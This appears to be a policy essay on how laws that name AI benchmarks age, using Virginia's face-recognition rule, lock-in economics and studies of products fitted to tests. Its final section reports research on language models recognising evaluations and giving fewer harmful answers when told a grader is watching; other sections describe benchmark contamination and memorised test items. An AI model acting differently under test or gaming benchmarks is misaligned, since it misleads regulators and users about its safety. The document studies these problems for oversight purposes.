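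The directive gave no false-match rate for either test. Its heading for the one-to-many results includes the code "R=1, T=0". In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), R is the number of candidates examined and T is the threshold. A search therefore counted as successful when the right person came first in the algorithm's list, however low the similarity score. Grother calls a search with T=0 "investigation", because a person reviews the candidates. Such a search returns candidates even if the person in the photo is not in the database. The 98 percent figure covers only searches for people who are in the database, so it doesn't measure how often officers would receive only wrong leads.

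The directive repeated the word "minimal" to describe demographic differences but didn't define it. Its list of approved products includes two later Innovatrics versions, 012 and 014. These may treat groups more evenly than version 011 did, but the directive gives police no figures to check this.

The office was more precise about versions, approving particular algorithms such as clearviewai-001 and idemia-011. It told police to confirm with the supplier that they were running an approved one. Otherwise a company could win approval with its best algorithm and sell a cheaper one. Police could also ask the office to review an algorithm that was not on the list, so the list could grow without a vote in the legislature.

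Approval by version has a drawback when software changes often. The State Police had a system whose algorithms updated automatically during routine maintenance, according to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025). Its annual reports listed version 014 for 2022 and version 015 for 2024. Automatic updates may leave officers running a version that nobody has approved, but police who block updates to stay on the list may keep using a worse product. Grother calls old algorithms a risk and recommends contracts that allow regular upgrades. In his example, two algorithms from 2014 failed to match photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart, but algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly.

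### What changed at NIST

The directive used the name Face Recognition Vendor Test and gave the old web address almost two years after NIST had dropped that name. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* explains that NIST split the test into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation, the second of which covers tasks such as estimating age or judging the quality of a photo. NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* records the change of names on 18 August 2023, although one supplier dates the new recognition programme to July.

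The purchasing office could not correct the test's name in the law. The 2022 act had put the same wording into separate sections on local police, campus police and the State Police, and only the legislature could amend them. The office seems to have treated the new programme as the old one, since its list includes Idemia's version 011, which appears to be the algorithm that Grother dates to 2024. That was sensible, but a rejected supplier could have argued that the law required a test that no longer existed.

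NIST kept developing the test. It keeps its photos secret and runs suppliers' software on them, which makes it hard to train a product on the test items. In summer 2025 it closed the programme until 8 September to upgrade its computers and introduce new datasets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* (2025). Virginia's law cited the programme rather than a dated edition (a static reference), so results on new datasets could count without an amendment, but the pass mark stayed at 98 percent.

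Results from October 2026 show that mark was easy to meet on the easier images. *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, published by Neurotechnology, a supplier that takes part in the test, reports NIST's figures for six scenarios. The summary table it draws on has one algorithm from each of 451 developers, though not every developer has a result in every scenario. The true-positive rates below are 100 minus the percentage of missed matches.

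| Photos compared | False-match rate | Median developer | Best developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 99.56% | 99.80% |
| Mugshots taken 12 or more years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 99.39% | 99.81% |
| Visa photos with border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.22% | 99.86% |
| The same, with heads turned at least 45 degrees apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 96.15% | 99.76% |
| Border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 95.30% | 99.72% |
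| Border photos with pictures from unattended kiosks | 1 in 100,000 | 86.83% | 96.66% |

At least half of the developers with a mugshot result reach 98 percent, most of them comfortably, but no developer reaches it on the kiosk pictures. The law left the choice of images to officials, and that choice can determine whether most of the market qualifies or no one does.

The purchasing office's choice of five datasets probably mattered more than the 98 percent threshold. An algorithm with the median result in every scenario would meet that threshold in three of the six, which satisfies the law but not the directive. Neurotechnology's algorithm meets it in five. The word "datasets" is ambiguous, because the six scenarios now draw on only four collections of photos. If it meant collections, no product could qualify through the one-to-one test. The office presumably counted scenarios, or used a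 longer list that NIST published at the time.

The NIST results still show differences between algorithms that the pass mark does not. The best algorithm misses about 2,000 of every million pairs of mugshots of the same person, and the median algorithm misses about 4,400. A buyer can use the results to choose the better product, but the law treated the two as equal.

The arrangement ended when the 2022 act expired on 1 July 2026. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* now again bars campus police from buying or using face recognition unless a statute expressly authorizes it. The section on the State Police lapsed on the same day. The expiry removed the outdated test along with the permission to use the technology, and no official had to decide whether the test was still suitable.

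Virginia's experience is better evidence of how such rules are drafted than of whether they cause harm. The Department of Criminal Justice Services found that no police department reported using face recognition in 2023 or 2024, although 3 of 154 departments said in a survey that they had. Most departments that had never considered it cited a lack of money or staff, or gave no particular reason. With so little use, nobody can tell whether the easy pass mark let through a product that would have misidentified people.

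### Increasing returns

Replacing the test would have been much harder for Virginia's legislature than changing a name and a number, which it could have done in an afternoon. Economists first worked out the reasons by studying machines and keyboards.

In his 1989 paper *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur studied technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them. In one example, technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 for every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 but gains 3 for every ten. The first person chooses A, which makes A slightly better for the second person, and so on. After 100 adoptions, A is worth 20. B would be worth 34 if everyone had chosen it instead, but no one had a reason to choose it first.

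Arthur also considered adopters with different tastes who arrive in random order. If a run of early adopters happens to prefer A, its lead can become so large that later adopters choose A even if they prefer B. The winner may therefore depend on the order in which people arrived.

Tests have increasing returns too. Once one state has named a test, the next can copy the wording, more suppliers have results ready, and more officials know how to read them. A better test starts with no past results and no trained users, so a rule-writer with a deadline will usually pick the familiar one. This can happen even if every official is competent and honest.

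Paul David made a similar argument from the history of the typewriter in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Typists learned the QWERTY layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. Retraining typists was also expensive. In AI testing, suppliers build software to run the named test and train staff to use it, and buyers learn to ask for its results. Each side has a reason to stay with the test as long as the other does.

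Unlike a keyboard, which works equally well however many people use it, a test can become a worse measure as more rules cite it, because suppliers then gain more from fitting their products to it. The test becomes more convenient for its users while its results become less informative. A hidden test such as NIST's should deteriorate more slowly.

### What a switch costs

In a made-up example, a health ministry requires ten chatbot suppliers to pass a test called Harm-1000. Someone then develops a better test. To switch, each supplier would have to spend €200,000 on new software, training and a fresh evaluation. The ministry would spend €1 million on checking the new test, setting a pass mark and reassessing approved products. The switch would cost €3 million in total.

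Suppose the new test would prevent €800,000 of harm a year for five years by keeping out unsafe products that now pass. The total benefit of €4 million makes the switch worthwhile, but most of it goes to the public. If the ministry's own budget saves only €100,000 a year, the ministry recovers €500,000 of the €1 million it spends. The suppliers pay €2 million between them and may gain nothing. Everyone who could start the switch would lose money on it, so Harm-1000 stays. This is lock-in, in which a test stays in use because replacing it costs too much, even though a better one exists.

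Keeping the old test would be the right decision if the new one would be saturated after three years, because it would then prevent only €2.4 million of harm, less than the cost of the change. AI benchmarks can become saturated that quickly, so a rule-writer should estimate how long a replacement will last as well as how much better it is.

Delay can also make a switch cost more than it is worth. If 20 more suppliers enter the market while the public uses chatbots no more than before, the cost of switching rises to €7 million and the benefit stays at €4 million. Replacing a test costs least while the market is still small, but that is also when officials have the least evidence that anything is wrong with it.

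The cost depends on how much of the test changes. If the ministry kept the format and scoring and replaced only the 1,000 requests, suppliers could reuse their software. The change would cost each of the original ten suppliers €20,000 and the ministry €300,000, for a total of €500,000. Because complaints about "a new test" may refer to very different expenses, an official should ask suppliers which parts they would have to rebuild.

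Suppliers cannot recover the money they have already spent on Harm-1000 whether or not the ministry replaces it, so that money should not count as a cost of replacement. It still affects how suppliers behave. An established company may have spent years learning to pass, and a new test would erase much of its lead over newcomers. That gives the company a reason to resist even if the new test were free. Suppliers that do badly on the old test have a reason to support the change. The ministry will hear from both groups in a consultation, and neither is a neutral judge of which test is better.

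### Past scores and legal safety

Changing the test also means that new results can't be compared directly with past ones. Grother can chart how one American company's error rate fell between 2017 and 2026 because NIST measured its algorithms on a common basis. If the health ministry switches tests and the average score improves, it can't tell whether chatbots became safer or the new requests are easier. It could link the two sets of results by running both tests on the same products for a year, but it would have to pay for both. Hobbhahn and colleagues' idea of resetting a threshold with a reference model would cost less, but it relies on one model that may do unusually well on one of the tests.

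It is worth spending some money to link old scores to new ones, but a long record is not worth keeping for its own sake. If suppliers have been fitting their products to the test, some of the steady improvement in the record is not real, and extending the record only adds more years of misleading scores.

Officials also have legal reasons to stay with a named test. A purchasing officer who rejects a bid for failing the test in the statute can cite the statute, but one who relies on a newer test has to show that the test is sound and that the bidder had fair notice. The officer bears the risk of a lawsuit, while the public gets most of the benefit of a better test. In Virginia, the purchasing office could and did ask for more datasets, but it could not approve a product that had never been through the NIST programme.

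Suppliers value the same certainty. Once a product passes the test named in the law, its maker can tell customers and courts that the company complied. A company may oppose a broader test even if it knows the current one misses an important fault, because the broader test would expose it to new claims.

People then build other documents and tools around the named test. Within about three years, Virginia had a list of approved algorithms, a model policy for police and a reporting guide. Police forces that used the technology had to publish the algorithms' names and, where applicable, links to outside test results. In a commercial market, vendors would also sell software that runs the test and writes the compliance report. If the test changes, the different organizations that control these documents and tools have to revise each one.

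Such documents may also misstate the rule. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), prepared for training prosecutors and police, describes the law as requiring 98 percent true positives "across all demographic groups". The law required 98 percent on at least one relevant dataset and, separately, minimal variation between groups. A reader would think the requirement stricter than it was and so see less need to change it. Anyone who replaces a test has to find these secondary documents as well as the law.

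### The interests of test owners

A test's owner usually gains when a rule names it. A private owner can charge for access, sell advice on passing, or license the items. It also has some reason to play down evidence that the test no longer works well, and it often knows more about that than any regulator. Academic designers gain citations and grants. A test can still be good when its owner has these interests, but the owner is a poor choice to decide alone when to retire it.

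NIST has only a mild financial interest in keeping its test in use, because it is a public body and tests suppliers' products for free. But demand for the test helps to justify its budget. The Security Industry Association reported in 2022 that Congress had told NIST to expand its face tests to meet "growing demand", as part of a $31 million appropriation for AI research and measurement. The association, which had its own interest because it represents the security industry, called the NIST programme the world standard for independent evaluation of face recognition.

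It also conceded that the programme was not set up to establish or certify an accuracy standard. Grother's 2026 slides appear to support this. Their list of what the benchmarks are has an exclamation mark, which means "not" in programming, before both "certification" and "procurement". Virginia had turned a programme for measuring and comparing algorithms into a pass-or-fail condition of purchase, which NIST does not seem to have intended. Before naming a test, a rule-writer can avoid this by asking its owner what decisions the results can support.

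The conflict is greater when a company designs a test and sells products that have to pass it. Abdu and Jacobs examine how AI companies present their own evaluations as standards. Such a company has a head start because it chose the definition of harm and developed its product with the test in mind. Rivals have to adapt to that definition even if their own is just as reasonable. If a regulator adopts the test, the company may also influence when it changes and what replaces it.

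Company tests can be good. A developer may know its models' faults better than any outsider, and publishing an evaluation lets others criticize it. But calling a test a "standard" suggests that a wider group has agreed on the method. An official should check this by finding out who wrote the items, who else has run them, and whether anyone outside the company can force a revision. If only the company can revise the test, a rule that names it gives a supplier part of the regulator's job.

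### The case for a shared test

The drawbacks of naming a test have to be weighed against those of doing without one. If ten suppliers sell to five states and every state runs its own test, the suppliers face 50 evaluations in total. With a shared test they face ten, and every state can read all the results. Small suppliers gain most, because an evaluation costs them a larger share of their revenue. Small buyers gain too. A rural police force could not assemble a million mugshots and hire statisticians, but it can look up NIST's results for free.

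A shared test may also improve products. An expert quoted by the professional association AFCEA suggested that when developers see a rival do much better, they learn that better performance is possible and rework their own products. Face recognition has improved a great deal under NIST's testing, but much of the improvement probably came from the neural networks that the field adopted during the same period. The two effects can't be separated because there is no record of how the field would have developed without the test. Public rankings may have produced the same competition without any law, since suppliers took part in the NIST programme long before Virginia required it.

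Some economists doubt that lock-in to inferior technology is common at all. David's typewriter story relied partly on US Navy experiments, which reportedly found that retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found the Navy study badly controlled and noted that August Dvorak, who had a financial interest in the layout, may have been involved in it. A 1956 government study found no benefit from retraining QWERTY typists on Dvorak. If the Dvorak layout was no better, QWERTY's survival is not an example of lock-in to inferior technology.

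Their objection weakens the most famous example of lock-in more than it weakens Arthur's reasoning, which shows that lock-in can happen but not how often it does. The objection also applies less well to regulation than to keyboards. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that when a better technology is worth the cost of switching, somebody can usually profit by organizing the switch, for example by offering early adopters a discount. Nobody could have done that for police software in Virginia, because the purchasing office would have had to require NIST's test even if a rival laboratory had given its own away.

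The dispute does suggest a useful standard of proof. To show that a test is locked in, a critic needs evidence that a better test exists and that its benefits exceed the cost of changing. The test's age and popularity aren't enough. By that standard, Virginia's reliance on NIST was not clearly a mistake, because the state had no obviously better test of face recognition. The weak points were the pass mark, the lack of a false-match rate and the undefined term "minimal", and the legislature could have fixed all three without replacing the test.

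Mueller goes further and argues that consensus standards, which interested parties agree on among themselves, adapt better than regulation. The Virginia case is some indirect evidence for this. NIST could add datasets and rename its programme without a legislature, while Virginia's law kept its original wording until it expired. NIST is a government agency, not a consensus body, but a technical committee has similar freedom to revise its own documents.

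Consensus can still be slow, as the delays to the European standards for the AI Act show. It also gives a say to suppliers that have invested in the existing test, who can delay a revision that a regulator could impose. Mueller's argument is therefore strongest where members want the change, for instance because a saturated test no longer lets them show customers that their products are better, and weakest where a new test would reveal a fault that most of their products share.

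## Checking whether products are being fitted to the test

An official who suspects that suppliers have fitted their products to a named test can give the products a second test. If the second test is no harder and the products do much worse on it, their scores on the named test are probably inflated. But a new test can be harder by accident, and some kinds of fitting show up only on a test with a different design.

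### Rewarding one task out of two

Economists explain the temptation with a model of a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses the example of teachers. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity and creative thinking, and some may cheat. The paper mentions a South Carolina teacher who gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

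In the model, the worker decides how much effort to put into each task and personally bears the burden of that effort. When the measured task is rewarded, the worker puts more effort into it. If that extra effort makes the other task harder, the worker does less of the other task. If it makes the other task easier, the worker does more of both.

Suppose a chatbot supplier's engineers can work on requests like those in the fictional Harm-1000 test, or on harms that the test leaves out, such as dangerous advice that emerges over a long conversation. Each engineer adds 1 point of safety when working on the tested requests and 3 when working on the untested harms, because most of the remaining danger is there. The supplier has some commercial reasons to care about safety, and it has four engineers on each task when the health ministry begins to reward good scores on the test.

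| | Engineers on tested requests | Engineers on untested harms | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reward | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| After, if the tasks compete | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| After, if the tasks help each other | 8 | 6 | 26 |

The tasks might compete because both need the same few specialists. But work on one might help with the other if the supplier builds a better filter for the tested requests and can easily adapt it to other harms.

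In the example, a supplier that assigns *t*₁ engineers to tested requests and *t*₂ to untested harms has a private cost of ½*t*₁² + ½*t*₂² + *k*·*t*₁*t*₂ − *m*(*t*₁ + *t*₂). *m* represents the supplier's ordinary reasons to work on safety, and *k* is positive when the tasks compete. The first case has *k* = 0.5 and *m* = 6, and the second has *k* = −0.5 and *m* = 2. The reward is worth 3 per engineer on tested requests, and the supplier adds engineers to each task until the extra cost equals the reward for that task.

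When the tasks compete, work on untested harms loses one engineer for every two added to tested requests. The reward therefore lowers total safety only if an engineer on untested harms adds more than twice as much safety as one on tested requests. If each engineer added 1 point, total safety would rise from 8 to 10.

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure the neglected task, the weaker the reward for the measured one should be. If the unmeasured work is essential and the worker can shift effort freely between tasks, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage with no reward for results. This assumes that the worker will do some of both tasks even on a fixed wage. A supplier whose customers don't care about safety might do no safety work without a test, so the result is not a general argument against pass marks.

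### Running a second test

In both cases in the example, the number of engineers working on tested requests doubles and the Harm-1000 score improves by the same amount, so the ministry needs another measurement to tell which case it is in. The usual choice is an equivalent test with new items written to the same specification.

1. Write the new items with the same mix of topics, lengths and styles as the named test, and keep them from suppliers.
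2. Run both tests on the same versions of the products, with the same settings and the same grader.
3. Run both tests on a few systems that nobody can have fitted to the named test, such as models released before it was published.
4. Calculate the gap between each product's two results, with a confidence interval, and compare the gaps.
5. Check whether the ranking of products changes, and whether different products pass.
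6. Repeat the comparison every year with new items, to see whether the gaps grow.

The older systems in step 3 help an official tell whether a product does worse on the new items because it was fitted to the test or because the new items are harder. If the new items are harder, the older systems should do worse on them too. Without the older systems, an official can still compare the products with each other, but will miss any fitting that all suppliers have done to the same degree.

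Suppose the ministry writes 1,000 new requests and uses them to test two approved products and five older chatbots. The table shows how many harmful answers each gave per 1,000 requests, and the pass mark is still 20.

| Product | Harm-1000 | Fresh test | Gap in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 40 | 2.5 | 1.1 to 3.9 |
| B | 18 | 24 | 0.6 | −0.7 to 1.9 |
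| Average of five older chatbots | 50 | 56 | 0.6 | −0.3 to 1.5 |

Product A's gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because the interval excludes zero. But the new items may be slightly harder, since the older chatbots' rate of harmful answers was also 0.6 points higher on them. Subtracting that difference leaves a gap of 1.9 points for Product A, with an interval of 0.2 to 3.6. Fitting probably improved its score, though perhaps not by much.

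Product B also passes Harm-1000 and fails the fresh test, but the gap between its two scores is the same as for the older chatbots, so the ministry has no evidence that the supplier fitted it to Harm-1000. Product A scores slightly higher than Product B on Harm-1000, by a margin that could easily be luck, but clearly lower on the fresh test.

Small samples would make this analysis inconclusive. With only 200 new requests and the same rates, the interval for Product A's gap would run from −0.3 to 5.3 points, which includes zero. With 1,000 requests but one older chatbot instead of five, the ministry could not rule out that harder items explained the whole gap. These calculations assume the products fail independently. In practice, products often fail on the same items, which usually makes comparisons between them more precise.

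*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that only 16 percent of the 445 benchmark papers reviewed by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

A small gap doesn't prove that a product is safe. A chatbot that refuses every request would score perfectly on both tests, so the ministry should include harmless requests and count the refusals. A supplier may also have fitted its product to the style of the test instead of its particular items, in which case new items in the same style would show no gap.

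### Pupils who retook an old test

A study of American schoolchildren shows how a new, equivalent test can fail to detect fitting to the test. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied third-graders in a large, poor urban school district that published its schools' test results. The district used a commercial test, labelled Test C in the paper, until 1986, then switched to Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 pupils in 36 schools.

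The scores are grade equivalents, so 3.7 is typical of a pupil seven months into third grade. In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 on Test C in 1986. The median fell to 3.7 when schools switched to Test B, then recovered to about 4.3 by 1990 as they got used to the new test. But when pupils took Test C again in 1990, the median school scored 3.83, about four months lower than in 1986. Without that retest, the recovery in scores would have looked like a recovery in mathematics teaching.

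Test C was the same test in both years, so a change in difficulty can't explain the fall. The researchers also compared the scores of about 750 pupils who took both Test B and Test C in 1990. After they adjusted for the age of the national norms, the median pupil scored seven months lower in mathematics on Test C than on Test B. That pupil was at the 67th percentile nationally on Test B and the 51st on Test C.

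Pupils might have tried less hard on a test that didn't count. To check, Koretz and colleagues gave about 135 other pupils a parallel form of Test B that also didn't count. These pupils scored within one month, or two percentile points, of their official results, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain the gap, although practice from the first sitting may have hidden a small effect.

The parallel form, in effect a new equivalent test, showed almost no fitting, but the gap appeared on a different test of the same subject. Schools had apparently prepared pupils for Test B's content and format without teaching its exact questions. An official checking an AI product should therefore run two comparisons if possible, one with new items in the old format and one with a test that measures the same quality in another way.

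The researchers also tried that second comparison. They wrote a test that covered the same content as Test B but used different types of questions, including open-ended ones, and used pupils in two other districts to adjust for its difficulty. Pupils in the main district scored 15 percentile points lower on this test in mathematics and 7 points lower in reading.

The evidence for reading was weaker. Scores on Test C had fallen by about four months since 1986, but pupils who took both tests in 1990 had about the same median grade equivalent on each. The study covers one grade in one district, and the researchers called their findings preliminary. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this line of research, points out that the district and the tests are unnamed, which makes the results hard to check. Koretz and colleagues had promised anonymity because districts feared the political consequences.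 One district still withdrew a few weeks before testing. An official who asks suppliers to join a voluntary comparison may meet the same reluctance.

### The untested side of the car

Crash tests are an even clearer example. The insurer-funded US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) rates cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In 2012 it introduced a test in which the driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles after the test began, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating.

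The institute later crash-tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings on the driver's side. Performance was good in one, acceptable in three, marginal in two and poor in one. In the poor one, a Toyota RAV4, the structure pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin than it had on the driver's side, and the door opened. Some of the other cars looked symmetrical under their bumper covers but still protected the passenger less well than the driver.

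Seven cars are a small sample, and part of the difference may have an innocent explanation. The supports for the steering wheel and pedals strengthen the driver's side of any car. Two of the smaller differences were within the normal variation between tests. IIHS had also encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly.

Even so, an extra check makes the test a likely cause. The institute's older crash test uses 40 percent of the car's width, and other organizations run a similar test on the right-hand side in countries where drivers sit there. When the institute ran the older test on the passenger's side of two cars, including the RAV4, both did about as well as on the driver's side. Their manufacturers had protected both sides against a type of crash that was tested on both sides.

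IIHS added a passenger-side test in 2017. By 2023, nearly every car it tested earned a good rating on both sides, according to its *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

Manufacturers had fitted cars to the driver-side test, but better ratings were still associated with fewer driver deaths. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, compared driver deaths in police-reported frontal crashes, adjusting for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles involved. Drivers of cars rated good were 12 percent less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction was 11 percent for cars rated acceptable and 5 percent for those rated marginal, though the 5 percent difference could be due to chance. Federal data don't identify the type of crash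 that the test imitates, so the study had to include all frontal crashes and probably understates the benefit in that type.

The side-impact test has a stronger record. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, cite a 2011 study that found that drivers of good-rated cars were 70 percent less likely to die in side crashes than drivers of poor-rated ones. They estimate that five of the institute's tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. That total is less certain, because it assumes that the share of good-rated cars would have stayed at its starting level without the tests. They tried to remove the effect of federal safety rules by comparing only cars with certain features, such as airbags, but they did not adjust for the driver's age or the car's weight. They also work for the institute.

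So a test can still have done some good even if a second test reveals a large gap. Drivers did get safer cars, although passengers had to wait for a test of their own. If an official finds a similar gap in AI products, widening the test may be better than abolishing it.

### Reruns of AI benchmarks

AI researchers have often rerun benchmarks with new items and found mixed results. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) describes a group that built a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, using the original method. The ranking of models hardly changed, which suggests that developers had not fitted their models much to the old images.

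*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reports that language models scored lower on GSM1k, a newly written set of problems, than on GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Yi-6B-Chat had the widest gap, scoring 43.7 percent on the old problems and 35.7 percent on the new ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 75.2 to 69.0 percent. Drops of that size would very rarely happen by chance.

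*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence because it controlled for difficulty. It used a language model to turn each problem into a template, with one program to choose new numbers and another to calculate the answer. It then tested 16 leading models of 2025 on the original problems and the new versions, using tests that included AIME, an American mathematics competition.

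| Benchmark | Difficulty for these models | Circulation of the original problems | Change on new versions, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Hard | Wide | −14.2 |
| AIME 2025 | Hard | Wide, but for less time | About half as large a fall |
| Beyond-AIME | Hard | Narrower | Almost none |
| GSM8K | Easy | Very wide | +0.35 |

On AIME 2024, average accuracy fell from 84.5 to 70.3 percent, and every model did worse. If rewriting the problems had made them harder, scores on Beyond-AIME should have fallen too. Cheng and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to the models' familiarity with particular problems. Models sometimes copied a step from the original solution that no longer applied to the new numbers. Experts checked 220 of the new items, including all those from AIME and Beyond-AIME, and accepted every one.

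The size of the drop is less certain than the 95 percent interval of 11.4 to 17.0 points suggests. The interval reflects differences among the 16 models, but AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and a different 30 might have given another result. The test also can't distinguish deliberate training on the problems from accidental contamination.

More recent models show similar gaps in programming. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compared models' success rates on 89 tasks and on versions with slightly changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rate fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent on the changed versions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent. Fitting may explain only part of these drops, because the changes may have made some tasks harder and the comparison had no control like Beyond-AIME.

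The same researchers found more direct evidence by letting models keep writing after they had answered a question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced other test questions that were not in its input, along with their answers. It did this for 96 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and repeated a spelling mistake from the original. A model could hardly have done that unless the test was in its training data.

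When the researchers gave no credit for such items, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmark results fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among four models. This adjustment is too strict as a measure of ability, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorized. A buyer should treat the new ranking as a reason to test the model on problems it has not seen.

An old model can outscore much better ones if someone trains it on the test answers. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, scored 97.3 percent on a mathematics benchmark after training on public test items. The best model on the public ranking, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, had 92.0 percent. Few suppliers would cheat so crudely, since buyers would notice at once that the product was poor, but the score alone would not reveal the cheating.

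Fitting products to a test does not always change their ranking. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that when researchers reworded benchmark questions, the models' ranking stayed largely the same, even though the results exposed weaknesses. A buyer could still use that ranking to choose the best product, but a regulator who sets a pass mark needs accurate scores, and every product might be worse than its score implies.

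### Safety scores that follow general ability

These reruns measured skills such as mathematics and programming. Scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, which is a further fault that fresh items would not reveal.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how common this is. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score, with the statistical method that Hobbhahn and colleagues later used, and calculated its correlation with the results of safety benchmarks across 26 chat models or a subset of them. They reversed some scales so that a higher score always meant a safer model. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures ranked the models identically.

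| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

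The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, so ETHICS scores tracked general capability more closely than scores on a typical capability test did. About half of the safety benchmarks also correlated strongly with general capability. Ren and colleagues call it safetywashing when a developer presents a gain in capability as progress on safety.

A larger model is unlikely to score better on a test whose scores correlate negatively with capability. On WMDP, a more capable model does worse unless its developer removes or suppresses the dangerous knowledge, so a good score is better evidence that someone did some safety work. The researchers point out that this does not prove the test is a good one.

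A rule that names a benchmark too loosely can run into this problem. BBQ, a test of social bias, has some questions that are ambiguous and others that give enough information to answer. Scores on the ambiguous questions correlated with capability at −0.37, and scores on the others at 0.77. A supplier told to "report its BBQ score" could choose to report only its score on the questions that give enough information.

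The correlations may be weaker among products that compete for the same contract. The study included models ranging from 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to many times that number, and size matters less when all the bidders sell large models. Greater capability may also bring real improvements, such as fewer false answers. A buyer would be right to value these but should not count them twice, once as capability and again as safety.

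More recent results are more mixed. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined four benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Models with more general knowledge tended to do better at the tasks, but general knowledge had no consistent relationship with safety. But the paper found other faults in the benchmarks. On R-Judge, in which a model decides whether an agent's behaviour was safe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of up to 22 recorded results. Models' rankings also depended on the benchmark.

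Coverage is another weakness. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 percent tested only risks that the designers had defined in advance. A fresh equivalent test would miss the same risks as the original, because it follows the same specification.

Before naming a safety benchmark, a rule-writer can cheaply check whether larger models score better on it, using a set of models that nobody has trained for safety or that all had similar safety training. If the larger ones do score better, the rule should compare each product with others of similar capability or use a different test.

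### Models that recognize tests

A product may also behave differently when it detects that someone is testing it. Engineers programmed Volkswagen's diesel cars to do this in emissions tests. A language model may learn to do it without being programmed to, since its training data contains many descriptions of AI tests.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 37 models with downloadable weights could tell test conversations from real use. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 50 percent. The best model scored 71 percent, compared with 82 percent for people in an earlier study, and 24 of the 37 models did better than chance.

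Much of the models' skill at recognizing tests depended on format. When the researchers used prompts in which a benchmark-like format no longer indicated a test, the best score fell to 62 percent, and several models that had done well dropped to about chance. But recognition can persist without showing in a model's answers. Simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity could still tell tests from real use almost perfectly after rewording had reduced the model's own answers to worse than chance. The models were small by current standards, at most 32 billion parameters, so these rates are weak evidence about the most advanced systems.

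To see whether recognition affects behaviour, the researchers gave 35 models harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark. The models complied with 18.0 percent of the original requests, and with 13.2 percent when the researchers added to the prompt that a grader would assess the answer.

This would matter a great deal near a pass mark. A chatbot that gives harmful answers to 2.5 percent of requests in normal use should fail the ministry's 2 percent threshold. If it cut its harmful answers by the same proportion whenever it recognized Harm-1000, its expected result would be about 1.8 percent, and its chance of passing would rise from 18 to about 70 percent.

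But the experiment does not show that models behave this way. When the prompt added that the situation was real, compliance fell further, to 12.2 percent. The models may have become more careful because either sentence made the request seem serious, whether or not they believed they were in a test. Nayan and colleagues also found that a model's ability to detect tests poorly predicted most of the other effects they measured. An official should therefore measure the change in behaviour directly instead of relying on how often a model recognises a test.

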